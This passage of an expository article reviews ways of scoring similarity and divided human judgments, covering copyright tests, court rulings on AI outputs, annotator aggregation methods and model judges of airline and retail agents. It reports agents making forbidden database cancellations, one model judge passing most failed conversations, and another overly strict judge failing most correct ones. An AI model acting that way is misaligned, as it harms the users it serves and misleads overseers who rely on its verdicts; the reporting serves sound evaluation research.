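PSALM can still detect changes that a count of matching words misses. Scharrenberg and Sun trained a small model on about 500 passages of older Dutch literature in translation, until it reproduced them almost perfectly. They then used a technique called unlearning to make it forget some of the passages. Exact matches with those passages disappeared, and average scores for style and content fell from nearly 1 to between about 0.15 and 0.35. Some individual outputs still scored as very similar, especially in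 their characters and fictional worlds. But the English version of the model had averaged about 0.2 before it saw any of the passages, so much of the remaining similarity may be ordinary resemblance between stories.

### How much the older work helps

Scheffler and colleagues, who are computer scientists, don't score separate features. They ask how much easier it is to produce the new work with the older one to hand. In their proposal, a copyright dispute would go like this:

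1. Both sides agree on the background material that anyone may use, including the unprotected parts of both works.
2. The plaintiff writes the shortest possible computer program that produces the new work from the background and the older work.
3. The defendant writes the shortest possible program that produces the new work from the background alone.
4. The court compares the costs of the two programs.

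derivation similarity = cost without the older work − cost with the older work

cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)

Running time is included because a very short program could try every possible text until it found the right one. That search would take so long that the penalty for running time would cancel the advantage of the program being short.

Suppose a new poem is 500 characters long, and 300 of them also appear in an older poem. Each character takes 8 bits to store. Without access to the older poem, a program that prints the new one must contain all 500 characters (4,000 bits), plus perhaps 100 bits of instructions. With access, it needs to contain only the 200 new characters (1,600 bits), but it needs 150 bits of instructions because it must also specify which lines to copy. We can ignore running time, which would add only about 20 bits even for a million steps.

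| | Older poet wrote the shared lines | Shared lines come from an old nursery rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without the older poem | 4,100 bits | 1,750 bits |
| Cost with the older poem | 1,750 bits | 1,750 bits |
| Derivation similarity | 2,350 bits | 0 bits |

In the right-hand column, the shared lines are part of the background, so both programs can copy them without penalty. The method therefore filters out unprotected material before it measures anything.

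Derivation similarity also detects copying that has been mechanically disguised. If the new poet replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, the two poems would share almost no words and ROUGE-L would be close to zero. But the plaintiff's program would need only one more short instruction, so the derivation similarity would barely change.

A retold plot is harder to detect. The program would still have to spell out the new wording, so having the older novel might save relatively few bits. The two sides could compare outlines instead of full texts, but someone would have to decide how detailed the outlines should be. That is the old problem of separating an idea from its expression, which Scheffler and colleagues leave to the courts. Courts would also have to decide how many bits are too many, since the framework has no cutoff.

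Scheffler and colleagues checked the framework against six past disputes, including *Feist*, and it agreed with the court each time. This is weak support because all six ended without a finding of infringement, so a method that gave every pair of works a score of zero would have agreed too. They described how the programs would work instead of writing them, and they sometimes used the court's own conclusions as inputs. In a dispute over scheduling software, for example, they started from the court's finding that the two programs had nothing protected in common.

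### What courts have said about AI outputs

On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss a claim by a group of authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein discussed two outputs, a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein ruled that a reasonable jury could find both substantially similar to Martin's work because they used its setting, plot and characters.

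IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reported that Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, which compares only the protected elements, but said the ordinary observer test would have led to the same result. Even so, one of Stein's reasons was that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel", the kind of language that critics of the Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test object to.

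In an earlier ruling in the news publishers' litigation, Stein found that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals because they repeated only unprotected elements and differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure. A summary of a novel is also much shorter than the novel, so the more important difference between the two cases is probably that Martin invented the events in his book, while the events in a news article are facts. A test that counts shared events would not detect this difference.

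The ruling on novels decided only that the claim could continue, not whether fair use would protect the outputs. Stein did not assess the authors' other examples, most of which he called "significantly less detailed" in the opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025). In December 2025, he allowed similar claims about outputs in another case against OpenAI, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*.

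OpenAI has since asked Stein to rule that its use of the books was fair. It argues that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online, and that they haven't hurt sales. By late November 2026, both sides had filed their final briefs but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). If OpenAI wins on fair use, the court may never decide whether the summaries are too similar.

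In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics brought by Germany's music rights society, the Munich Regional Court went further and held that a model reproduces lyrics if it has memorised them, even when they exist only as probabilities within the model. Scharrenberg and Sun, who describe the judgment as preliminary, report that the court rejected OpenAI's reliance on an EU exception for data mining. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user who typed the prompt, responsible for what the model reproduces. Memorised lyrics are closer to verbatim copying than to a borrowed plot, so the decision offers little guidance on how much similarity is too much. Under the court's reasoning, though, a model could infringe without ever producing the lyrics during an evaluation.

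US judges still require copyright owners who sue over an AI system's outputs to make a plausible case for substantial similarity, as Whitford (2026) reported in May in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test*. In July, a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers from the artist's work. The artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to the originals, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The headline suggests that the dispute may continue. Judges have also been unwilling to treat AI outputs as automatically non-infringing at this early stage, as Naraghi notes in *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims*.

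### Why a low score doesn't clear a model

A low score on any of these tests means that the system's outputs rarely had the features the test measures, but the outputs may still infringe. Suppose a test clears 950 of 1,000 stories. If adjudicators would find infringement in 4% of the cleared stories, the test would miss 38 infringing stories. The developer can't tell whether the figure is 4% or zero without asking adjudicators to judge some of the cleared stories.

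To calibrate a test properly, researchers would need outputs with a wide range of scores, and independent verdicts on each one from many people given the same instructions. They might then learn, for example, that 35% of adjudicators find infringement in stories that score 0.5. No such collection of verdicts exists for AI outputs. The US rulings so far concern whether a claim can go ahead, and only one judge has decided each dispute. The forty music disputes have repeated judgments, but people wrote those songs. Avery and Schuster's mock jurors rated only a few images, and their ratings rose when they thought an AI had made the second image.

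## Scoring a model against divided judgments

Even if researchers collected many verdicts on each AI output, they would still have to turn those verdicts into a standard for scoring a model. The usual standard is one label per output, but some of those labels will be wrong.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a safety filter has true accuracy a, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. The filter matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there are only two options.

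measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect filter scores 80% and a filter that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 because random errors multiply every gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. The better filter still scores higher on average. But even if both filters label the same answers, evaluators need about three times as many answers to be as confident of the difference as they would be with correct labels.

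Random labeling errors distort a measured harm rate more when harm is rare. If a chatbot gives harmful answers 1% of the time and 5% of labels are wrong, its measured harm rate is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, annotators would flag about 59 as harmful, and about 50 of those would be safe. A second chatbot that gives harmful answers half as often would have a measured rate of about 5.5%, so the difference would be hard to detect.

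An evaluator who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation:

true harm rate = (measured rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

But the result is very sensitive to e. With a measured rate of 5.9%, an evaluator who thinks 4% of labels are wrong will estimate a true rate of 2.1%, twice the real figure, and one who thinks 6% are wrong will get a negative number.

Mistakes often fall on the same answers instead of at random. Let s be the share of answers with wrong labels, r the filter's accuracy on the other answers, and c the share of the wrong labels that the filter reproduces:

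measured accuracy = (1 − s)r + sc

true accuracy = (1 − s)r + s(1 − c)

A filter that reproduces more than half of the wrong labels will score higher than its true accuracy. Suppose annotators label 100 answers and get 20 wrong, marking sound medical advice as harmful because it mentions drugs. Two filters each classify 76 of the other 80 answers correctly. The filter that reproduces 18 of the 20 mistakes scores 94% but is 78% accurate, while the one that reproduces only two scores 78% but is 94% accurate. Testing more answers with the same labeling errors would make evaluators more confident in the worse filter.

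### Ten answers and five annotators

Evaluators can combine votes in several ways, and the choice can change which model wins. In this invented example, five annotators label ten answers harmful (H) or safe (S):

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | Verdict share for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | H | H | H | 100% |
| 2 | H | H | H | H | S | 80% |
| 3 | H | H | H | S | H | 80% |
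| 4 | H | H | S | H | H | 80% |
| 5 | S | S | S | S | S | 0% |
| 6 | S | S | S | S | H | 20% |
| 7 | S | S | S | H | S | 20% |
| 8 | S | S | H | S | S | 20% |
| 9 | S | S | H | H | H | 60% |
| 10 | H | H | S | S | S | 40% |

Filters X and Y both agree with at least four annotators on each of the first eight answers. On answers 9 and 10, X matches annotators C, D and E, while Y matches A and B.

Majority vote labels answers 1 to 4 and 9 harmful and the rest safe. Filter X matches all 10 labels and filter Y matches 8. If one annotator had switched from "harmful" to "safe" on answer 9, its label would have flipped and the filters would have tied at 9.

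### When a majority is wiser than its members

The main argument for majority vote is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), describes the theorem as applying to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote and whose members are competent and independent. In the standard version, each member has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

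The theorem makes the music experiment look more promising than it was. Listeners who heard the recordings matched the court about 58% of the time. If each listener had an independent 58% chance of being right on any given dispute, a majority vote of 28 listeners would be right about 80% of the time, counting a tie as half right.

But a 58% average doesn't mean a 58% chance on every dispute. Most listeners may be right about some disputes and wrong about others. The table compares the theorem's assumption with two invented mixtures that have the same average:

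| Listeners in the panel | 58% are right about every dispute | 80% are right about 60 disputes in 100, and 25% about the rest | 85% are right about 40 disputes in 100, and 40% about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 28 | 80% | 60% | 49% |
| 101 | 95% | 60% | 41% |

In the third column, a large panel is almost always right about 60 disputes and almost always wrong about 40, so adding listeners barely helps. In the last column, the larger panel does worse because most listeners are wrong about most disputes, and a single listener has a fair chance of disagreeing with the majority.

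Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The last column shows that even this conclusion needs an assumption about how mistakes are spread across cases.

Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors' votes have a common cause in the evidence they all see. An expert witness who misleads one juror about a melody may well mislead the other eleven. An unclear guideline can likewise lead annotators who never meet to make the same mistake.

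Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one option is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe this as the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results. If the standard permits either verdict, a larger panel gives a better estimate of what most people would say, but there is no correct answer for the majority to converge on.

### Estimating who is reliable

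Majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were interested in patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody may know the true response. Their method assumes that each item has a hidden true label and works like this:

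1. Use the majority labels as a first guess.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with that guess, and estimate how often they label harmful answers harmful and safe answers safe.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the chance that each answer is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guess, until they stop changing.

For step 3, the odds that an answer is harmful are:

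odds = (share of harmful answers / share of safe answers) × the product, over all annotators, of (chance of their vote if the answer is harmful / chance of their vote if it is safe)

In the table of votes, every annotator matches the majority on eight of the ten answers. A and B both differ from it on answers 9 and 10. C, D and E also differ from it twice each, but on different answers. Each annotator therefore starts with an estimated accuracy of 80%, so a "harmful" vote multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a "safe" vote divides them by 4. Half of the majority labels are harmful, so the odds start at 1. Answer 9 has three "harmful" votes and two "safe" votes, which give it odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of being harmful.

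The next rounds change the result:

| Round | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | Chance that answer 9 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% | 21% |
| 4 | 95% | 64% | 1% |

A and B gain weight because they differ from the majority only on answers 9 and 10, where the majority label is least certain. C, D and E lose weight because each twice voted alone against the other four. As A and B gain weight, their votes on answers 9 and 10 look more likely to be right, which raises their estimated accuracy further. The method eventually reverses both labels, so filter Y now gets 10 out of 10 and filter X gets 8.

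This is an improvement if A and B were more careful. But they gave identical labels to all ten answers, which is good evidence that they are accurate if they judged separately and have little in common, and much weaker evidence if they share a prejudice or one copied the other. The calculation gives the same result in either case because it assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed.

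The method works best for annotators who are consistently harsh or lenient. Suppose a harsh annotator labels 95% of harmful answers harmful, but also 30% of safe ones. Their "harmful" vote multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by only about 3, while their "safe" vote divides those odds by 14. Evaluators can therefore use a harsh annotator's votes without adopting their threshold for harm.

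The method is less suited to annotators whose accuracy depends on the subject, because it assumes an annotator's error rates are the same for every answer. If only the annotator with agoraphobia recognises the harm in an answer about going outdoors, the method will probably count that vote as a mistake and give the annotator less weight on similar answers later.

### STABLEVAL

Dawid and Skene's method produces probabilities, but evaluators often round them to a single label. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep the probabilities instead. If the estimates had stopped at round 2, answer 9 would count as 0.56 of a harmful answer, not as a whole one. For quality ratings with several levels, each level is worth a certain amount of credit, such as 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct:

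credit for an item = sum over levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

A model's score is its average credit. Bonagiri and colleagues also add prior counts when they estimate error rates, so they don't treat someone as perfect after only a few votes.

The researchers mainly want a stable ranking. They rank the models using all the annotators, then using random subsets of them, and measure how much the positions change. STABLEVAL helped most clearly on MT-Bench, a benchmark for which 65 people had judged 960 answers from six models. Annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers. When the researchers varied the annotators, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. With all the annotators included, the three methods ranked the models identically.

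Results on the other datasets were less impressive. Two of them compared only two systems each, and every method ranked the pair the same way every time. In the smallest dataset, two annotators judged 39 medical summaries from six systems, and STABLEVAL's ranking was less stable than majority vote's (0.59 compared with 0.50).

Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the correct labels. The figures below are the mean squared errors of the models' scores, in thousandths:

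| Simulated condition | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, rounded | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of annotators are adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |
| Nine labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Three labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |

Rounded Dawid–Skene labels gave the most accurate scores in every condition Bonagiri and colleagues tested. They write that STABLEVAL consistently improves on majority vote, but it did worse with three labels per item, a common number in real projects. Even when 40% of annotators were adversarial, majority vote put 98.8% of the models in the right order, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

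A stable ranking can also be wrong. An alphabetical list of the models would stay the same whichever annotators were sampled. If every annotator dislikes the same harmless style of answer, random subsets of them will keep penalising a model that uses it.

### Scoring against the verdict share

Evaluators can also skip the single label and ask how well a model predicts the split. The model gives each answer a probability of being harmful, and evaluators compare that figure with the verdict share:

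error = average of (model's probability − verdict share)²

If filters X and Y can predict only 0% or 100%, their errors on the ten answers are 0.056 and 0.096 respectively. A third filter that predicts 50% for answers 9 and 10, and otherwise makes the same predictions, has an error of 0.026. A prediction of 50% can't be scored sensibly against a majority vote, but this method rewards a filter for predicting which answers divide people.

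Kraus and Kroll recommend scores of this type when disagreement reflects people's beliefs and experience, because ordinary accuracy needs one correct label. They suggest measures such as cross-entropy, which penalizes overconfidence more severely. If a model assigns zero probability to an answer being harmful and even one annotator labeled that answer harmful, the penalty is infinite.

The verdict share is an estimate. If three of five annotators call an answer harmful, most of the wider population could easily disagree. Evaluators would need about 90 randomly chosen people to measure a share near 60% to within 10 percentage points. They need fewer votes per answer to estimate an average score over many answers, because much of the sampling error cancels out.

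Kraus and Kroll used divided judgments to choose between two filters for a company's question-answering tool. The stricter filter blocked 988 of 7,795 questions that the other allowed. They asked 80 people whether 50 of these blocked questions called for a subjective or value-based response. About 16 people judged each question, and agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). With Yes scored as 1, Maybe as 2 and No as 3, the averages clustered near 1.4. They concluded that the stricter filter suited users better.

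That conclusion goes beyond what participants said. Someone can think that a question calls for an opinion and still want the tool to answer it. The averages also hide how participants' answers were divided, since a question scores 2 whether everyone says Maybe or half say Yes and half say No. The share of participants giving each answer would distinguish the two cases.

Scoring a model against the verdict share doesn't require a hidden true label, but the best possible score goes to a model that reproduces the panel's votes exactly, including those that reflect mistakes or prejudice.

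### Letting raters tick more than one answer

A verdict share doesn't show whether annotators chose firmly or reluctantly. Suppose the five annotators label answers 9 and 10 again, but may now tick both options if both seem reasonable. On answer 9, everyone ticks only their original choice. On answer 10, A and B tick only "harmful", while C, D and E tick both.

| | Picked "harmful" | Picked "safe" | Ticked "harmful" | Ticked "safe" |
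|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 9 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Answer 10 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The annotators really do disagree about answer 9. On answer 10, all five accept "harmful" as a reasonable label, although the majority picked "safe".

Suppose we test two model judges on answer 10. The first ticks only "safe" as reasonable. The second ticks both labels as reasonable but picks "harmful" when it has to choose. Under majority vote, the first judge is right and the second is wrong. If we instead add up the squared differences between each judge's ticks and the human tick rates, the first judge has an error of (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 1.16, and the second has an error of (1 − 1)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

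*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the study that proposed this rating form. It tested how much such reversals matter, using nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. Each model rated every item repeatedly, sometimes picking one option and sometimes ticking every reasonable one.

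The human raters in these datasets had always picked a single option, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which options they would have ticked if allowed more than one. They varied the chance that someone who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have ticked the positive one. They then selected the best judge under each of several measures of agreement with people, and tested the selected judges on two practical tasks: deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is.

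Judges selected with the usual single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing all the options that people and models ticked. In a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one single-choice measure, and choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. This happened even when the simulated people never ticked a second option, because the models did. In one version of the analysis, raising the chance of a second tick from 0 to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs. An output counted as toxic if at least half the raters would tick "toxic", so many outputs must have been at or just below that cutoff.

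The 31% is the worst case, and some single-choice measures did much better. One that compared the full spread of people's picks with the judge's did nearly as well as comparing ticks until the chance of a second tick reached about 20% to 30%. The models' behaviour suggests that chances this high are realistic, since their estimates on the fluency task ranged from 10% to 53%. But people may not behave like the models, so a test with real human ticks would be more convincing.

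The tick-all form doesn't have to replace existing data, because about 100 items that people had rated both ways were enough to correct the single-choice ratings almost as well as complete information would. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to add a "Maybe" option where possible and define exactly when raters should use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend the tick-all form, though it may take raters more effort.

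### Which method suits which disagreement

The best method depends on why the annotators disagree:

| Method | Random slips | Harsh or lenient annotators | Personal reactions to particular answers | A standard that permits both verdicts | A bias that everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reduces them | Reduces the effect if harsh and lenient annotators balance | Reduces the effect if the reactions cancel out | Hides it | Keeps it |
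| Dawid–Skene, including STABLEVAL | Reduces them and gives careless annotators less weight | Corrects for them | Treats them as mistakes | Treats it as uncertainty about one true label | Keeps it |
| Verdict share | Mixes them into the share | Mixes them into the share | Records them, without separating them from slips | Records a split, but not its cause | Keeps it |
| Ticking every reasonable answer | Mixes them into the tick rates | Mixes them into the tick rates | Records them, and shows whether people accept the other verdict | Records it, if raters notice it | Keeps it |

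Evaluators could use Dawid and Skene's method on a batch of clear answers to find careless annotators, then score models against the remaining annotators' verdict shares on contested answers. They would have to check that the annotators they removed were careless and not just in a minority. Having those annotators rate the same answers again a few weeks later would help, because someone with an unusual but settled view should give mostly the same labels, while a careless person is more likely to change them.

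None of the methods can correct a bias that all the annotators share. If all five called answer 1 harmful only because they knew an AI wrote it, every method would still treat it as one of the clearest cases in the set.

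## Changing how people judge, or letting models judge instead

The scoring methods all start from votes already cast. Evaluators can also try to get more consistent votes by changing the question, the instructions or what adjudicators know when they answer.

### Splitting one question into three

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied AI agents that handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The tasks came from the tau2-bench benchmark, in which an agent can change a database, for instance by cancelling a reservation. Two annotators separately labelled the same 120 conversations by answering three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the company's written policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

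| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Policy followed (first attempt) | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Policy followed (after a change of criterion) | 74.2% | 0.31 |
| Right decision about the database | 75.0% | 0.48 |

The annotators agreed least about policy, although both had the policy document in front of them. They met once and decided to judge only how things stood at the end, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the mistake would count as compliant. They then separately relabelled all 120 conversations.

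Raw agreement rose by nine points, but kappa didn't rise. Both annotators answered "compliant" more often under the new criterion, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Whether the new criterion made the annotators more consistent therefore depends on how one corrects for chance. The new criterion also changed the question they were answering, and a company that wants to know whether its agents ever break the rules would have preferred the old criterion.

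Splitting the question showed where the annotators disagreed. Im never asked for a single overall verdict to compare with, so the results don't establish that splitting reduces disagreement. Even after the second attempt, the annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. The annotators were Im and a coworker, and strangers might have agreed less.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

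A rubric splits a judgment much more finely, into a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with asking which of two answers is better. They had 51 practising lawyers give 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences on answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. An AI model wrote the answers at three levels of quality, following instructions on how thorough, precise and nuanced to be.

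Lawyers who compared two answers chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put that answer ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. On individual rubric criteria, answers of different quality levels tied about three-quarters of the time, so much of the work of filling in a rubric didn't help separate better answers from weaker ones.

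Yang and colleagues also pooled the judgments on each task and checked the resulting ranking against the intended one. The rank correlation was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. The gap looks so large partly because pooling magnifies small differences. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang pointed out that enough lawyers, each right only 51% of the time, would produce a perfect ranking if they judged independently.

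The better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, then asked lawyers to compare the pairs again. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. This implies that lawyers chose the longer, weaker answer slightly more than half the time in the new pairs. If the estimate holds for all the comparisons, lawyers would pick the better of two equally long answers only about 56% of the time. However, thorough legal work may need more words, and length could also have influenced the rubric scores.

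These results don't measure consistency directly. A lawyer's preference matched that of the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, but they were usually looking at different versions of the answers, and the study gives no equivalent figure for rubrics. The intended ranking is also uncertain. When another AI model had to choose between "excellent" and "good" answers, it chose the "excellent" one in only 69 of 100 pairs, so some of the lawyers' supposed mistakes may have been sound judgments.

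Comparisons have a more basic limitation for anyone who needs a verdict. Researchers usually turn them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If judges pick answer A as more harmful than answer B 75% of the time, A's strength is three times B's. Multiplying every strength by ten would leave every prediction the same, so the strengths can rank ten answers from most to least harmful without showing whether any of them is harmful. Evaluators could compare each answer with a fixed borderline example, but whoever chose the example would be setting the threshold.

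### Rewriting the standards after disagreement

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI writes standards for judging AI answers about the news. Senior experts first explain how they would assess particular answers, and a small team turns their explanations into draft standards. Other experts then apply the draft separately. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team assumes its wording is unclear and rewrites it. The target is a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67.

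Two experts used the final standards to label new items. Their agreement was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, 0.69 on whether a source was state-controlled, and only 0.65 on which way a non-neutral answer leaned. Goldfarb and colleagues don't report agreement under the earlier drafts, so it is unclear how much rewriting the standards helped.

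Some of the agreement on neutrality comes from how the standards define it. If a user asks a chatbot to argue for one side, the standards count a one-sided essay as neutral and a refusal as a failure. Two experts who follow that rule will agree about an essay that many readers would call biased. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the only one or the best.

Goldfarb and colleagues also accept that experts sometimes disagree at a deep level, not just over wording. They call this "reasonable pluralism" and have a larger group decide, by majority vote if necessary. They admit that the resulting single label hides ambiguity that may matter, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future. They also don't know whether another equally qualified panel would have set different targets.

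### Experts, discussion and blinding

Courts use expert witnesses to help jurors. In a simulated music copyright lawsuit, Lee and Moshirnia (2022, *Do Experts Matter?*) found that musicologists had little or no effect on jurors when each side called its own. A single court-appointed expert had a significant effect, but only on jurors without musical training or knowledge.

An expert can change jurors' minds without making juries more consistent. If one expert moves a whole jury in the same direction, its members will probably agree more with each other, but a second jury that hears a different expert could end up further from the first. The disagreement between juries would depend on whom the court appointed. Neutral experts might still make trials fairer, since Lee and Moshirnia point out that little-known musicians may be unable to afford a musicologist. Yen (2024), in *The Evidentiary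 Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation*, thinks courts currently use musicologists in ways that confuse juries, but that they can help jurors identify formal similarities and understand whether those suggest copying. Jurors would still have to decide how much similarity is too much.

Discussion is the other traditional remedy. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries to decide similar cases, changing everyone's pseudonyms so that members didn't realise they had already worked together. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever majority they began with. Combining people's views without discussion made the results less consistent. Earlier research had suggested that a chance remark early in a discussion could lead the same group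 to a different verdict the second time.

According to the legal publishing site JD Supra, the researchers concluded that trust in groups is well founded only when groups deliberate. That seems generous, since the juries only matched individuals. The experiment also tested whether a jury repeats its own verdicts, not whether different juries agree. If 60% of people would call an answer harmful and discussion simply confirmed the first majority, two panels of five would reach the same verdict about 57% of the time, compared with 52% for two individuals.

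Evaluators don't need to discuss every item. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for online moderators that uses machine learning to help choose which cases a panel reviews. In tests on two datasets and with moderators working on real cases, the system made decisions more consistent and revealed hidden disagreements.

An easier change is to hide who made the work. If nobody learns that an artist copied or that a company used AI, there can be no gaps like those Balganesh and colleagues and Avery and Schuster found between groups told different things. Blinding would remove that bias but not the noise within each group. Im hid from annotators which AI model had handled a conversation, but had no unblinded group for comparison, so the study can't show how much difference blinding made.

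Blinding has practical limits too. Annotators may recognise an AI system's style, and jurors normally hear the evidence of copying before they consider similarity. A court could put the two questions to separate juries, but it would then need to seat a second jury.

### Consistent and wrong

An evaluator who wants repeatable verdicts can replace people with a model judge. Im had GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, judge 2,160 conversations twice each, and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's answer key, which checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

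| Evaluator | Repeats its own verdict | Matches the answer key | Kappa with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 98.2% | 56.2% | 0.07 |
| A rule that passes every conversation | 100% | 53.4% | 0 |

The judge behaved almost like the rule, passing 92.3% of the conversations that failed against the answer key, perhaps because an agent can be polite while making a forbidden cancellation. An adjudicator who passes every conversation is perfectly consistent but useless, because the verdict is the same whether or not the agent failed.

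The answer key is sometimes wrong, but it matched about 82% of the annotators' final labels on whether the request was handled correctly, compared with 58% for the judge. On policy compliance, which the annotators had also struggled to assess, none of the automatic methods in the main comparison did better than answering "compliant" every time.

Stronger models helped, though not simply. Im reran the 120 labelled conversations with fuller transcripts, both with and without the policy document:

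| Model judge | Forbidden database changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document barely affected the weaker model, but it made the stronger one so strict that it failed most of the good conversations. Rerunning either judge would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when the verdicts were compared with human labels.

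### The same cases for models and judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They used four versions of the appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent, as students in the earlier experiment had. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to act more like the judges, but none worked.

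With four versions, only about eight judges can have decided each, so the evidence about judges is thinner than the evidence about the model. A second comparison had a clearer answer. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a dispute in which the court had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

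Posner doesn't think this makes the models better judges. Law students also tend to apply rules rigidly, and few people would want to be judged by them. If sympathy is irrelevant to the appeal, the federal judges were biased and the model was right to ignore it. But if experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice, a model that never does so fails at part of a judge's job. The experiment shows only what influenced the judges, so it can't be used to determine which interpretation is right.

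*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with ordinary people on 25 questions about whether something was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked people's, which is encouraging because "reasonable" is about as vague as "substantially similar". But a model's answers can track the average human answer across questions without showing how evenly people were divided on each one.

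*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree with one another on legal questions much more than models do, even when the models come from different families and get different prompts. That may be partly because models learn from much of the same text and so aren't independent of each other.

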